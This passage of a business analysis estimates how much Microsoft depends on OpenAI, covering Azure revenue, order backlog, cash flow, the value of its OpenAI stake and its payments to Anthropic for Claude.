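Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI as a customer is far easier to measure. In the September quarter, when OpenAI brought Microsoft the $10 billion that Bishop reported, Azure's revenue was $33.17 billion, up 48 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The $10 billion equals 30 percent of Azure's revenue, but OpenAI's true share is lower because the $10 billion includes the share of its own revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

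In August, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70 percent of its AI revenue to OpenAI. If the analysis used the $24.1 billion that Microsoft earned from OpenAI in the year to June, Microsoft's total AI revenue was about $34 billion. The percentage measures OpenAI's share of that revenue, not how much of the work in Microsoft's products its models do, although the headline could suggest the latter. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) pointed out that Microsoft does not disclose its profit on the business.

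Orders for future years are even more concentrated. Microsoft reports them as "commercial remaining performance obligation", the revenue that business customers have committed to but Microsoft has not yet earned. *FY27 Q1* puts the total, which includes contracts for products other than Azure, at $677 billion on September 30, up 73 percent in a year.

OpenAI's last known share, at the end of 2025, was 45 percent, or about $281 billion. OpenAI then paid Microsoft roughly $22 billion over the next three quarters, if the first two were close to the average for the year. Assuming that OpenAI neither added nor canceled orders, its share of the September total was:

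- 281 ÷ 677 ≈ 42 percent, if none of the payments reduced its outstanding orders
- (281 − 22) ÷ 677 ≈ 38 percent, if all of them did

New contracts could have changed this considerably. On the January earnings call, managers told worried investors that the other 55 percent of orders came from many industries and had grown 28 percent in a year, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. They also said customers had already contracted for most of the chips Microsoft was buying, often for the chips' whole useful life. Those contracts protect Microsoft only as long as the customers, of which OpenAI was the largest, can pay.

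Microsoft has a lot of money at risk if OpenAI cuts back. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft's operations produced $58 billion in cash in the September quarter, but free cash flow was only $18.6 billion. Microsoft spent the other $39 billion or so on property and equipment, such as data centers. It could offer the capacity OpenAI gave up to others, but it might have trouble finding buyers for that much at the same price.

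### The stake in OpenAI

Microsoft still owned about 27 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, counting investments that convert into shares, according to Game Industry Library (2026), which summarizes a Microsoft quarterly filing.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is probably worth more now than the $135 billion it was worth in October 2025. The price Amazon reportedly paid for its own stake implies that OpenAI is worth about $1 trillion. At that valuation, Microsoft's 27 percent would be worth $270 billion. If new investors have since reduced its share by a tenth, to about 24 percent, it would be worth $243 billion. Both figures are rough because Amazon's percentage is rounded and Amazon invested in stages.

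Little of this shows up in Microsoft's profits. Microsoft reported a net gain of $207 million from its OpenAI investments in the September quarter, after a loss of $3.1 billion a year earlier. These accounting results don't measure the stake's market value. A fall in OpenAI's value could still cost Microsoft far more than the company is likely to save soon by using MAI models.

### Purchases from Anthropic

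Microsoft's bill for Claude is the cost that MAI models could cut most directly. The latest public estimate, from July 2025, is at least $480 million a year. The bill could have risen since then as Copilot use grew, or fallen as Microsoft moved requests to its own models.

At the 2025 rate, Microsoft pays Anthropic about $120 million a quarter, a little over 1 percent of what it receives from OpenAI. Anthropic is also a customer and has agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, more than 60 times what Microsoft would pay it in a year at that rate.
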